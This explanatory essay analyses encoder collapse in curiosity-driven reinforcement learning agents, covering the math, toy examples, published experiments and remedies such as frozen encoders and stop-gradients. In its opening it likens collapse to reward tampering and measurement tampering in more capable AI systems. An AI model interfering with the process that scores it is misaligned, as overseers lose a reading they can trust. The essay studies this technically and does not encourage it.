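# Encoder collapse in curiosity-driven agents as a case of a system corrupting the instrument that scores it

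## What does a curiosity reward measure, and with what instrument?

A curiosity-driven agent is a machine learning system that predicts what it will observe next at each step and receives the size of its error as a reward. This steers it towards situations it cannot yet predict. In many versions, a neural network called the encoder first compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called features, and the agent's predictions and errors concern only these features. Encoder collapse occurs when the encoder stops passing on information about the world. In the extreme case, every observation gets the same features, so prediction becomes trivial and the reward no longer measures anything.

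Described that way, collapse looks like a system corrupting the instrument that scores it. AI safety researchers worry about similar problems in far more capable systems, which they call reward tampering (interfering with the process that produces the reward) and measurement tampering (making measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur). Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on the details of encoder collapse, starting with what the instrument is for.

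### Rewards from inside the agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. The part of the system that chooses actions is called the policy. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual objective as a discounted sum, in which a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. Because γ is between 0 and 1, early rewards count more than late ones.

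An agent's reward normally comes from outside it, for example from the score of a game. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse. One standard test is a maze in the game VizDoom, with nine rooms and four possible actions, where the agent gets +1 for reaching a vest and zero for everything else. From the farthest starting point, the shortest route takes about 350 steps, and the attempt ends after 2,100. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it will almost never reach the vest, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is worse, because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that learning algorithms often fail to find a single reward in games of this kind. Designers could write denser rewards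 by hand, but doing so for every task would be impractical.

The remedy came from work with a somewhat different aim. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber wanted controllers to gather good training data for their own models of the world, a job that other researchers had mostly left to random search. His companion paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), proposes giving the controller reinforcement whenever the model's expectations and reality disagree. As the model learns, the disagreement shrinks and so does the reinforcement. The controller then gets "bored" and moves on to something it still predicts badly. This is attractive for sparse-reward problems because prediction errors occur at every step, including the thousands of steps on which the game gives no reward.

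The approach is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 self-generated objectives into one framework. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, a plain prediction-error reward was competitive with more elaborate objectives.

### One step of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Later papers keep building on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). A single step in the VizDoom maze illustrates all its parts.

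The observation sₜ is a stack of four small greyscale frames, the current one and the three before it, each 42 by 42 pixels. That makes 7,056 numbers. The policy picks an action aₜ, say a turn to the left, and the game returns a new observation sₜ₊₁. The encoder, written φ, turns each of the two observations into 288 features. A second network, the predictor (also called the forward model, and written f), takes the old features together with the action and outputs a guess at the new features. The module then compares the guess with the features that the encoder actually produced, and the squared error becomes the curiosity reward:

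rₜ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here rₜ is the curiosity reward for step t, and η is a positive constant that sets its scale. The features of the new observation are φ(sₜ₊₁), and φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction of them, f(φ(sₜ), aₜ). The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the two, feature by feature. With two features instead of 288 and η = 1, a prediction of (0.5, 0.2) against actual features of (0.9, −0.1) gives differences of 0.4 and 0.3 in size. Their squares add up to 0.25, and the reward is half that, 0.125.

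The policy trains on this prediction error plus the game's own reward, while the predictor trains on the same transition to reduce the error. The agent therefore gets very little curiosity reward for a corridor it has walked fifty times, and more for a room it has never entered.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed features. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its prediction, surprisal equals the squared distance between prediction and outcome, up to a constant factor and an added constant, which is why the reward uses a square. The curiosity reward therefore measures surprise, but only about features, which the encoder determines.

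The agent predicts features of the next image rather than its pixels because pixel error can reward it for watching things that don't matter to it. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model, and the pixel location of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the error and the reward stay high for as long as the agent keeps looking. The agent could spend its whole training in front of a tree, even though it cannot move the leaves and they cannot affect it.

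Pathak and colleagues instead wanted features that capture only what the agent can control and what can affect it without being under its control, such as a vehicle with another driver. They got these features by training the encoder on a side task called inverse dynamics, which is to infer the action taken between two successive observations. Whatever the training method, the encoder determines what can count as a surprise. If it drops the leaves, they can never produce an error, and the same would be true of a door if it dropped that.

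### The reading and the intended quantity

The encoder and the predictor together make up the measuring instrument, meaning everything that turns events into the reward number. That number is the reading. The designers care about something else, the intended quantity, which for curiosity is how much there is still to learn from a transition. Burda and colleagues state the aim of the large-scale study in nearly those terms, as a reward "relating to how informative the transition was".

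Reading and intended quantity can come apart, and Schmidhuber had already noticed as much in 1991. The companion paper defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment, and warns that a controller rewarded for raw errors will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable. It keeps collecting reward there although the model cannot be expected to get any better. His answer was to reward the improvement in prediction and leave the error itself out of it. In Schmidhuber (2019), *Unsupervised Minimax*, he puts this as rewarding the first derivative of the model's errors over training. He tried the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random, and the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. (Random search was the only rival in that comparison, so the result does not show how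 much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.)

Even if improvement is the better target, much later work went back to raw error because improvement was hard to compute. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues still described methods based on it as computationally demanding and hard to scale. Recent papers still distinguish between the two kinds of reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes a tractable reward built on improvement, sorts earlier work into rewards for error and rewards for falling error, and places the Intrinsic Curiosity Module among the former. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) counts a reward derived from the system's improvement among the defining features of computational curiosity. By that standard, the module's reward is a proxy for one based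 on improvement, which leaves the question of when it is a good proxy.

That depends on why a prediction fails. In the distillation paper Burda and colleagues name four sources of prediction error:

1. Too little training data. The predictor has seen few similar cases.
2. Randomness. The outcome depends on chance, as with a coin toss.
3. A model that does not fit. The predictor lacks information it would need, or belongs to too limited a class of functions to express the right answer.
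4. Trouble in learning. A good predictor exists within the class, but the training process fails to find it.

Prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from a lack of data. Suppose the agent returns to the same spot a hundred times. If the error was high because the agent lacked data, each visit supplies some, and the error and the reward fall. The early error was then a fair sign of how much there was to learn. A coin toss, however, is as hard to predict on the hundredth visit as on the first. More visits don't help much if the predictor is the wrong kind, either. Trouble in learning is slightly different, because there is something to learn and a better training method might succeed, but this agent is still rewarded for returning without learning it.

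In practice all four contribute to the error at once, and the reading is a single number that does not separate them. Xie and colleagues use the standard terms for the most troublesome pair, epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge) and aleatoric uncertainty (inherent randomness). They consider telling the two apart one of the most important problems for curiosity methods.

Randomness, an ill-fitting model and trouble in learning all make the reading too high, so the agent keeps earning reward in places where more experience teaches it little or nothing. The encoder is the part of the instrument that can cause the opposite error, a low reading where plenty remains to be learned.

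### What a good instrument needs

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues set three requirements for a feature space, which also serve well as a specification for the instrument. The features should be compact, meaning few in number and free of irrelevant detail such as the movement of leaves. They should be sufficient, meaning they contain all the important information, because otherwise the agent may get no reward for exploring something that matters. They should also be stable, so that the same observation gets the same features late in training as it did early on.

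A curiosity reward has to change over time, because the method relies on new things becoming familiar as the predictor improves. If the encoder is still learning, however, the features drift too, and Burda and colleagues want stable features to keep this second source of change small. Drift can change the reward even when the predictor is no better or worse than before. If the features and the predictor's guesses all shrink to a tenth of their size, for example, the squared error falls by a factor of a hundred.

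The requirements conflict. Raw pixels are sufficient and perfectly stable, but far from compact. An encoder that ignored its input and always output the same features would be perfectly compact and stable, but not sufficient. Low prediction error cannot establish sufficiency, because information that never reaches the features produces no error.

### Who trains on the error

Much then depends on what trains the encoder, and in particular on whether the prediction error does. For the other two components, the policy and the predictor, the idea of curiosity itself determines which should raise the error and which should lower it. Schmidhuber describes them as players in a minimax game, in which the controller (the policy) maximises the errors that the model (the predictor) minimises. The policy raises the error by steering towards transitions that the predictor gets wrong, and the predictor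 lowers it by learning from them.

The game does not determine how the encoder should be trained, and designers have made quite different choices. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply curiosity to language models working on open mathematical problems. The observation is the model's internal state at one token (a word or piece of a word), and the action is the next token. They train both halves of the instrument, the encoder and the predictor, together to reduce the same error that supplies the bonus, so only the policy is trained to increase it. They acknowledge that constant features would satisfy this training objective, and that the formulation does not guarantee that the encoder will avoid them.

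The Intrinsic Curiosity Module trains its two networks on a joint objective that gives the prediction error a weight of 0.2 and the side task of recovering the action a weight of 0.8. As written, this objective lets the encoder reduce the prediction error too, though the side task influences the encoder more strongly. The large-scale study includes an option to use an encoder with random weights that are never trained. Keller and colleagues feed their curiosity modules from a larger world model and protect that model with a stop-gradient, which treats a value as fixed during a training update. The curiosity error can then affect the world model only through the experience the agent collects.

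A designer can even train the encoder to raise the prediction error. Predictability minimisation, a method from the 1990s that Schmidhuber reviews alongside curiosity, does this to produce informative, independent features rather than to drive exploration. A predictor estimates each feature from the other features of the same input, and the encoder learns to make those estimates less accurate.

| Component | What its training does to the prediction error | What sets the direction |
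|---|---|---|
| Policy | Raises it | The idea of curiosity: the error is the policy's reward |
| Predictor | Lowers it | The idea of curiosity: the predictor learns from its mistakes |
| Encoder in CURIO (Feng and colleagues) | Lowers it | Design choice: encoder and predictor share one objective |
| Encoder in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (Pathak and colleagues) | Lowers it, at weight 0.2 | Design choice: recovering the action has weight 0.8 |
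| Encoder with fixed random weights (Burda and colleagues) | Nothing | Design choice: the encoder never trains |
| World model behind a stop-gradient (Keller and colleagues) | Nothing directly | Design choice: other objectives train the world model |
| Encoder in predictability minimisation (Schmidhuber) | Raises it | Design choice, outside curiosity: the encoder works against the predictor |

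## How does a learned encoder collapse?

An encoder can collapse when its own training lowers the prediction error that serves as the reward. CURIO trains its encoder this way outright, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does so in part. The problem is easiest to see with every other training signal removed, which leaves a single objective for the encoder φ and the predictor f:

L(φ, f) = E ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

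Here E is the average over the transitions the agent has recorded, so L is the average curiosity reward, up to a constant factor. The encoder appears twice in L, in the predictor's input and in its target. Training can therefore reduce the error by improving the predictions or by changing the target.

If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers, c, for every observation, a predictor that always outputs c is always right, and L is zero, the lowest value a squared error can take. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) call this a trivial solution in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that learn features by predicting their own future features, usually to help them perform a task and not as a source of reward.

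They trace the problem to a lack of grounding. Many reinforcement learning agents learn to estimate future reward by comparing one of their own estimates with a later one. Each comparison includes a reward that the environment supplied, so an arbitrary constant estimate will normally be wrong, even though the method sounds just as circular. L has no such fixed reference. Observations enter it only after the encoder has transformed them.

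### Shrinking the features

From almost anywhere, training can lower the loss by moving towards a perfect but useless solution. If the encoder multiplies all its features by some number s and the predictor scales its predictions to match, every prediction error changes by a factor of s, and the squared error by s². Halving the features therefore cuts the loss to a quarter without making the predictions any more informative about the world.

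We can work this out by hand in a world with two states, A and B. At each step the world switches state with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, so over time the two states are equally frequent. (Tang and colleagues use the same chain for a different purpose, to study where their training equations come to rest.) Let the encoder output a single feature, 1 in state A and −1 in state B. From A, the next feature is on average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and from B it is 0.8. The best linear predictor therefore multiplies the current feature by −0.8.

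Starting from A, the predictor guesses −0.8. Nine times in ten the world moves to B, where the feature is −1, and the squared error is 0.04. One time in ten it stays in A, and the squared error is 3.24. The average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36, and by symmetry it is the same from B. Other choices of feature give smaller errors:

| Feature in A | Feature in B | Best multiplier | Average squared error | Does the feature separate A from B? |
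|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.0036 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

With features of 1 and −1 for the two states, the predictor has nothing left to learn. The remaining error of 0.36 comes from randomness in the world, so only a change to the encoder can reduce it further. Shrinking the features to 0.1 and −0.1 makes the loss a hundred times smaller under the same prediction rule. Giving both states the same feature reduces the error to zero, but the encoder then no longer distinguishes between them.

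Features of 0.1 and −0.1 are not yet a collapse in the strict sense, because they still separate the two states and multiplying by ten would restore them. If all features shrink at the same rate, surprising transitions still earn relatively more reward than familiar ones, and a system that rescales its rewards might show no change.

Even with the best possible predictor, the loss in this example is 0.36s², so reducing s lowers it whenever s is above zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If it acts directly on s, it shrinks s by a constant fraction at each step, so the feature decays exponentially towards zero.

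Schmidhuber's remedy for randomness, rewarding improvement, does not solve this problem. In the one-step version that *Curiosity-Critic* describes, the reward is the drop in prediction error after a single training step. If the encoder is also training, that drop can come from shrinking features. In the two-state world, reducing the feature scale from 1 to 0.1 lowers the error by 0.3564, and the agent would be rewarded as if it had learned something.

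### Which information goes first

An encoder with hundreds of features can partially collapse, losing some distinctions and keeping others. To see which distinctions are at risk, imagine an observation with three independent lamps. The first switches between on and off at every step, the second follows the two-state chain above, and the third is set by a coin toss at each step. Each lamp has its own feature, which is 1 for on and −1 for off.

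Once the predictor has learned all it can, its errors on the three lamps are 0, 0.36 and 1. Shrinking the first feature doesn't reduce the loss, while shrinking the third reduces it most, so training removes the third lamp, the coin toss, fastest. This seems useful, because Pathak and colleagues wanted features that ignore things like leaves in a breeze, and minimizing the loss removes such features without any extra mechanism.

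But those figures assume a predictor that has finished learning. An untrained predictor that always guesses 0 has an error of exactly 1 on all three lamps. The loss does not distinguish errors that will fall with practice from errors that will not, so the encoder's training shrinks all three features equally. This is a problem for curiosity because the first lamp follows a rule that the agent could learn and the third does not. The reward should draw the agent towards the first lamp, but the encoder may be erasing that lamp from its features.

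Whether the encoder keeps the first lamp depends on whether the predictor learns the lamp's behavior before the lamp's feature shrinks to zero. The lamp always switches, so the predictor's multiplier, p, should be −1. If the feature has size x, the squared error is x²(1 + p)². Training starts at x = 1 and p = 0 and changes both in very small gradient steps. The error can reach zero because p reaches −1, as the designers intend, or because x reaches 0.

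If both train at the same speed, x and 1 + p stay equal as they shrink, so the feature is gone by the time the predictor has found the rule. If the predictor trains twice as fast as the encoder, x settles at about 0.71, and at ten times the speed it settles at about 0.95. So an encoder can lose a perfectly predictable pattern just because it adapts too quickly relative to the predictor. This is a toy calculation with one feature and one multiplier, but it agrees with Tang and colleagues, who count a fast predictor among the conditions for avoiding collapse.

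Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, derive a similar result for many features at once. Their setting is image recognition, where a network receives two slightly altered copies of a picture and the predictor has to guess the features of one copy from those of the other. They divide the feature space into independent directions, called eigenmodes. Along each direction the predictor simply multiplies its input by a number, λ. If training can change the target as well as the guess, the component z along a direction changes at the rate

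dz/dt = −η(1 − λ)² z

where η is now the learning rate. The factor (1 − λ)² is positive unless λ is exactly 1, so every other direction shrinks, and the directions with λ furthest from 1 shrink fastest. At λ = 0.9 the rate is 0.01η. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.81η, which is 81 times as fast.

Halvagal and colleagues compute the predictor from the correlations among the features instead of training it, so in their analysis λ for each direction depends on how strongly the features vary along it. The directions with the least variation therefore collapse first. As the variation along them shrinks, their λ falls further below 1, which makes it shrink faster.

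Since λ reflects strength and not predictability, the formula does not prove that unpredictable information disappears first. But in both this formula and the lamp calculation, a direction shrinks at a rate set by the predictor's current error on it, whatever the cause of that error. The two copies of a picture are nearly the same, so the right multiplier is about 1, and (1 − λ)² is the predictor's squared error relative to the size of the feature. For the lamp, the corresponding term is (1 + p)².

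Halvagal and colleagues checked the formula on a small linear network with 15 inputs and 10 features. When they let gradients flow through the target, the eigenvalues decayed exponentially, as predicted, and a version with a simple nonlinearity behaved similarly. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, the eigenvalues instead grew without limit. Shrinking to nothing is therefore a particular risk of squared distance, which the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses for its reward.

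Partial collapse is also harder to guard against than complete collapse. According to *AVL-JEPA* (2026), which concerns predictive models of an environment, most defences rely on overall statistics such as the variance of the features or their rank (the number of independent directions they use). Those statistics can look normal even after the features have lost information about how the environment responds and changes. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) similarly warns that features which have not collapsed may still be insensitive to differences that matter for the task. In the VizDoom maze, an encoder could produce richly varied features from the wall textures that contain no information about a door.

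### Exploration without a usable reading

After a complete collapse, once the predictor has matched the constant, every transition earns zero curiosity reward. Training improves a policy by favoring actions that lead to more reward than others, and the curiosity reward no longer differs between actions. Entering a new room earns the same as walking the same corridor for the fifty-first time. The game's own reward still counts, but in a sparse-reward game the agent almost never receives it.

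Results from the VizDoom maze suggest how much encoder collapse could hurt an agent's performance. Pathak and colleagues report that, starting 270 steps from the vest, their curious agent scored 100% and the same learning algorithm without curiosity scored 0%. An agent whose encoder had collapsed from the start would be in much the same position as the agent without curiosity.

When an encoder partially collapses, the agent keeps exploring, but its reward depends only on the features the encoder still represents. The policy drifts towards transitions the predictor still gets wrong. This may be worse than an obvious failure, since the agent's activity and reward both look normal.

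A reading near zero can also undo behaviour the agent had already learned. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros using curiosity alone and then moved it to the third level. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After 1.5 million more iterations on the new level, still using only curiosity, the average fell to 97.5. They explain that the agent got stuck at a hard spot and had already learned to predict everything leading up to it, so it received almost no curiosity reward and the policy "slowly degenerates". They compare this to boredom, and nothing in their account points to a fault in the encoder. But the policy receives only the reward value, so a near-zero value from a collapsed encoder would presumably do similar damage.

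*From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey of the field, lists as a weakness of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module that its reward may vanish during training and then no longer encourage exploration. This complaint has the same ambiguity. Designers want the reward to vanish once an agent has mastered its environment, but a collapsed encoder also makes it vanish, and it is impossible to tell from the reward alone which has happened.

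### Where researchers have observed collapse

Direct measurements of collapse inside a curiosity-driven agent are hard to find. In the 2017 paper on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, Pathak and colleagues tested for collapse only indirectly. They replaced the curiosity network with sources of random noise (uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian) and used the noise as the reward in the 270-step maze. None of these agents reached the vest, and the researchers concluded that their module "does not learn degenerate solutions".

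The check establishes that an arbitrary reward is not enough to solve the maze. However, the encoder's features were not measured, and a fully collapsed encoder would give a reward close to zero rather than noise. The 0% score of the agent without curiosity is better evidence against complete collapse. If the encoder had collapsed completely early in training, the curious agent should have done about as badly, but it did better. Neither comparison can rule out partial collapse.

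Most of the measured cases come from self-predictive agents, which train on the same kind of error but generally do not use it as a reward. Tang and colleagues generated 100 small random environments and learned two features in each. The features were initially unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0, where 1 would mean they were copies of each other up to scale. When the researchers let gradients flow into the target, the features started to align. With a stop-gradient protecting the target, they still tended to collapse partially at larger learning rates or when the researchers added noise to the predictor.

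*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) reports experiments with larger networks, in which agents learned four simulated robot tasks using an encoder that produces 50 features. It tracks collapse by estimating the rank of those features on batches of 512 inputs. The rank began at the full 50. When training could change the target, the rank fell to a low value and the agents also earned less reward. The fall was worse on tasks whose inputs contained more numbers, with a range of 17 to 376 across the tasks. A stop-gradient reduced the fall. Replacing squared distance with a measure of the difference between probability distributions also reduced it, but some collapse remained.

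The evidence from Atari games is less direct. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, trained agents on 26 games for 100,000 steps each, which is just under two hours of play. On their scale, 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of a human expert. The median results were:

- 0.415 for the full method, which protects the target.
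- 0.346 for a comparable agent that does not predict features at all.
- 0.278 for a variant in which the encoder supplies the targets without a stop-gradient.
- 0.040 for a variant that uses plain squared distance instead of a normalised one.

Predicting features without protection was thus worse than not predicting them, and plain squared distance left the agent only slightly better than random play. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this last result to collapse, but they inferred it from the scores and did not measure the features, so some other failure of training could have contributed. They also suspect that the game's reward, which also trains the encoder, works against collapse. If so, a curiosity-driven agent with no reward from the game would be more prone to collapse than their agents were. By their account, an earlier method called DeepMDP, which used plain squared distance and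 an unprotected target, needed the additional task of reconstructing the observation to keep its features from collapsing.

More recent work mostly treats collapse as a known hazard to design around. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) calls it the central difficulty for world models that predict their own features, because collapsed features are useless for planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) lists what existing models of this kind rely on to avoid it, including pretrained encoders, extra training signals and slowly updated copies of the encoder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, names eleven methods that use frozen targets to avoid collapse.

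Curiosity research has followed this practice. BYOL-Explore, a 2022 agent, uses the error in predicting its own learned features to drive exploration, which makes it one of the designs most exposed to collapse. Tang and colleagues report that the component that learns those features stops the gradient at the target. Few collapses have been reported in curiosity-driven agents, probably because researchers seldom publish an agent without some protection against collapse.

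## What keeps the encoder from collapsing?

An encoder collapses when its training can lower the prediction error by making the target easier to predict. Designers have four main ways to prevent this. They can leave the encoder untrained, train it on a different task, keep the target fixed during each update, or penalise features that stop varying. These methods differ in their drawbacks and in what information the encoder can still lose.

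### Freezing the encoder

The simplest protection is an encoder with fixed random weights. Training then updates only the predictor, so it can reduce the prediction error only by improving the predictions. The fixed weights also keep the features stable.

Untrained features can be useful because a random network has no tendency to drop whatever is hard to predict. Two screens that look different will usually get different features, and in a visually simple game that may be enough.

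In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents learned from curiosity alone, without receiving the game's score. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well merely by trying to stay alive. With random features, the curious agent collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games. With features from inverse dynamics, the side task of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, it did so in 75%. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in only 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48.

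Game reward is only a proxy for exploration, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-driven agents did worse than random play. Still, the figures suggest that an encoder for Atari games barely needs training.

In Super Mario Bros, however, learned features transferred better than random ones when the scenery changed. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level and then let them continue on a new one, still with curiosity as the only reward. The earlier training helped with both kinds of features when the new level had the same daytime colours, but only with learned features when the colours changed from day to night. One plausible reason is that a random network responds to colour as readily as to shape, so familiar obstacles look new at night. The researchers call for more tests before drawing a general conclusion from two pairs of levels.

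Random network distillation also freezes the encoder, but it changes the question that the predictor has to answer. The predictor no longer forecasts the next observation. It receives that observation and tries to reproduce the features that the frozen encoder φ assigns to it, and the reward is its squared error:

rₜ = ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The prediction target is now a fixed function of the input, so chance cannot make it unpredictable. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the encoder, which makes it capable of copying the encoder exactly. Burda and colleagues, who introduced the method, conclude that it avoids two of their four sources of prediction error: randomness and a model that cannot represent the target.

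If the predictor copied its target perfectly, however, the reward would vanish even for places the agent has never seen, so the method only works if the predictor generalises imperfectly. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training left it imperfect in the way the method needs.

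On Montezuma's Revenge, the method reached a final average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Burda and colleagues also ran an agent that predicted the frozen features of the next observation from the current observation and the action, as in the large-scale study. It scored 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it across. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting reward for a prediction error that could never fall. Its encoder could not collapse because it was never trained, but freezing it did not remove the error caused by the game's randomness.

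Freezing the encoder stops training from destroying information, but the encoder must preserve that information from the start, and a frozen network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If a game's images differ only slightly in brightness, for example, a random network may give all of them nearly the same features, so the agent begins with an encoder that has almost collapsed. Burda and colleagues therefore consider normalising the inputs crucial. They subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between -5 and 5. They get the first estimates of both statistics from an agent that acts randomly.

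### Training the encoder on a different task

With a frozen encoder, the designer has to hope that the random features contain what matters. Pathak and colleagues instead gave the encoder a task that requires information about the world. In inverse dynamics, a network g receives the features of two successive observations and assigns a probability to each possible action. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent really took:

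L_I = −ln g(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

Changing the encoder cannot change which action the agent took, so the action provides a fixed reference that the plain prediction error lacks.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the agent uses the four actions in VizDoom equally often. With constant features, the best g can do is give each action a probability of 1/4, so L_I is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the features let g give the right action a probability of 0.9, L_I is about 0.11. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module weights L_I by 0.8 and half the squared prediction error by 0.2, so a complete collapse would lower the joint objective only if it reduced the second term, before weighting, by more than about 5.

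The side task protects the information in the features, but it doesn't stop the encoder from shrinking them. If the encoder halves all its features, g can double its own weights and infer the action as well as before, while the squared prediction error falls to a quarter.

The protection also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent moves forward 97% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 1% of the time, g can predict the action quite well without looking at the features. A constant encoder then produces a loss of only about 0.17 instead of 1.39, so the side task does much less to prevent collapse.

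The method worked well in the VizDoom maze. The curious agent earned a perfect score when it started 270 steps from the vest. When Pathak and colleagues made the task harder by moving the start to 350 steps away, it still earned a perfect score in two of its three runs (66%). An agent without curiosity never reached the vest from there, and neither did one that predicted pixels. These figures all rest on three runs per method.

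A further test of whether the features leave out irrelevant things replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step version of the maze. As expected, the agent with inverse dynamics features again scored 100%, since random flicker in a fixed part of the screen doesn't help identify the agent's action. The agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

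Noise that the agent can influence is harder to filter out. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The picture then helps to infer the action, because a new picture suggests that the agent has just changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse dynamics features and random features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

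Inverse dynamics can also discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep things like another driver's vehicle, but the loss encourages the encoder to keep only information that helps identify the agent's last action. An approaching vehicle usually does not help, and neither does a door that opens some time after the agent presses a switch. According to Burda and colleagues, the method's main potential drawback is that its features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

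A designer can train the encoder on a less selective task. The large-scale study also included a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers that a second network uses to rebuild it. This encoder has to keep the vehicle and the door, but it may also keep leaves in a breeze. Its features performed no better than random or inverse dynamics features, and sometimes worse, and training was somewhat unstable. Any encoder that keeps learning also lacks the stability of a frozen one.

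### Holding the target still

Under some conditions, the prediction error can safely train the encoder if a stop-gradient blocks gradients through the target. Training the encoder can then lower the error only by improving the predictor's inputs. After each update, the changed encoder produces a new target. Constant features remain possible, but training no longer pushes the encoder towards them.

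For the lamp that switches at every step, the feature shrank to nothing when the encoder and predictor trained at the same speed without protection. With a stop-gradient and otherwise identical training, the feature grew from 1 to about 1.41 and stayed there, while the predictor learned the lamp's rule, its multiplier moving from 0 to −1 and settling there.

Tang and colleagues prove a more general result. Let Φ be a table with one row for each state of the world and one column for each feature. The predictor multiplies a state's features by a matrix P, so the table A = ΦP contains its predictions for all states. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A, which is the rate at which the loss changes when each prediction changes slightly and the target stays fixed. Suppose the predictor is always optimal for the current features. The proof then takes four steps:

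1. Because P is optimal, no small change to it can lower the loss. The loss changes with P at the rate ΦᵀG, so ΦᵀG = 0.
2. With the target held fixed, the encoder also affects the loss only through A. Gradient descent therefore changes it at the rate dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.
3. Multiplying both sides by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ, which is zero by the first step.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) plus the transpose of the same matrix. Both are zero, so ΦᵀΦ never changes.

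Each diagonal entry of ΦᵀΦ is the sum of one feature's squared values over all states, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features overlap. If none of these entries can change, features cannot shrink, and two features that start out different cannot become copies of each other. Each feature moves only at right angles to all the current features, so they rotate together like a rigid frame. Without the stop-gradient, the second step would include an extra term for the target, which the predictor's optimality would not cancel.

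Tang and colleagues call ΦᵀΦ the covariance matrix, but it doesn't subtract each feature's average, so a feature can become constant without changing ΦᵀΦ. In the two-state world from the previous section, suppose a single feature starts at 1 in state A and 0 in state B. Their equations move it to 0.71 in both states. The sum of squares stays at 1, as the theorem requires, but the feature no longer distinguishes A from B. If k features start out independent, at most one independent combination of them can become constant, so at least k − 1 still vary between states. This loss matters little to an encoder with 288 features, but it can leave a one-feature encoder unable to tell any states apart.

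Under stricter assumptions, the theory also describes which features the encoder tends to learn. If the world is as likely to move from one state to another as to move back, and the training data cover all states equally, training favours patterns that one step of the world preserves or reverses most strongly. Tang and colleagues measure this with a quantity that never decreases during training. The lamp that always switches scores 1, the lamp that switches nine times in ten scores 0.64, and the coin toss scores 0. So the encoder tends to keep the learnable lamp, which simply minimising the error could have erased, but training can stop before it reaches the best set of features.

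Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse in their random environments despite a stop-gradient, and it grew worse as they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 10 or added more noise to the predictor. The proof suggests why large steps do harm. A step of finite size η at right angles to the current features adds η²VᵀV to ΦᵀΦ, where V is the direction of the step. The features then grow slightly instead of shrinking, but they may grow in a shared direction and become more alike. Noise in the predictor breaks the condition in the first step of the proof.

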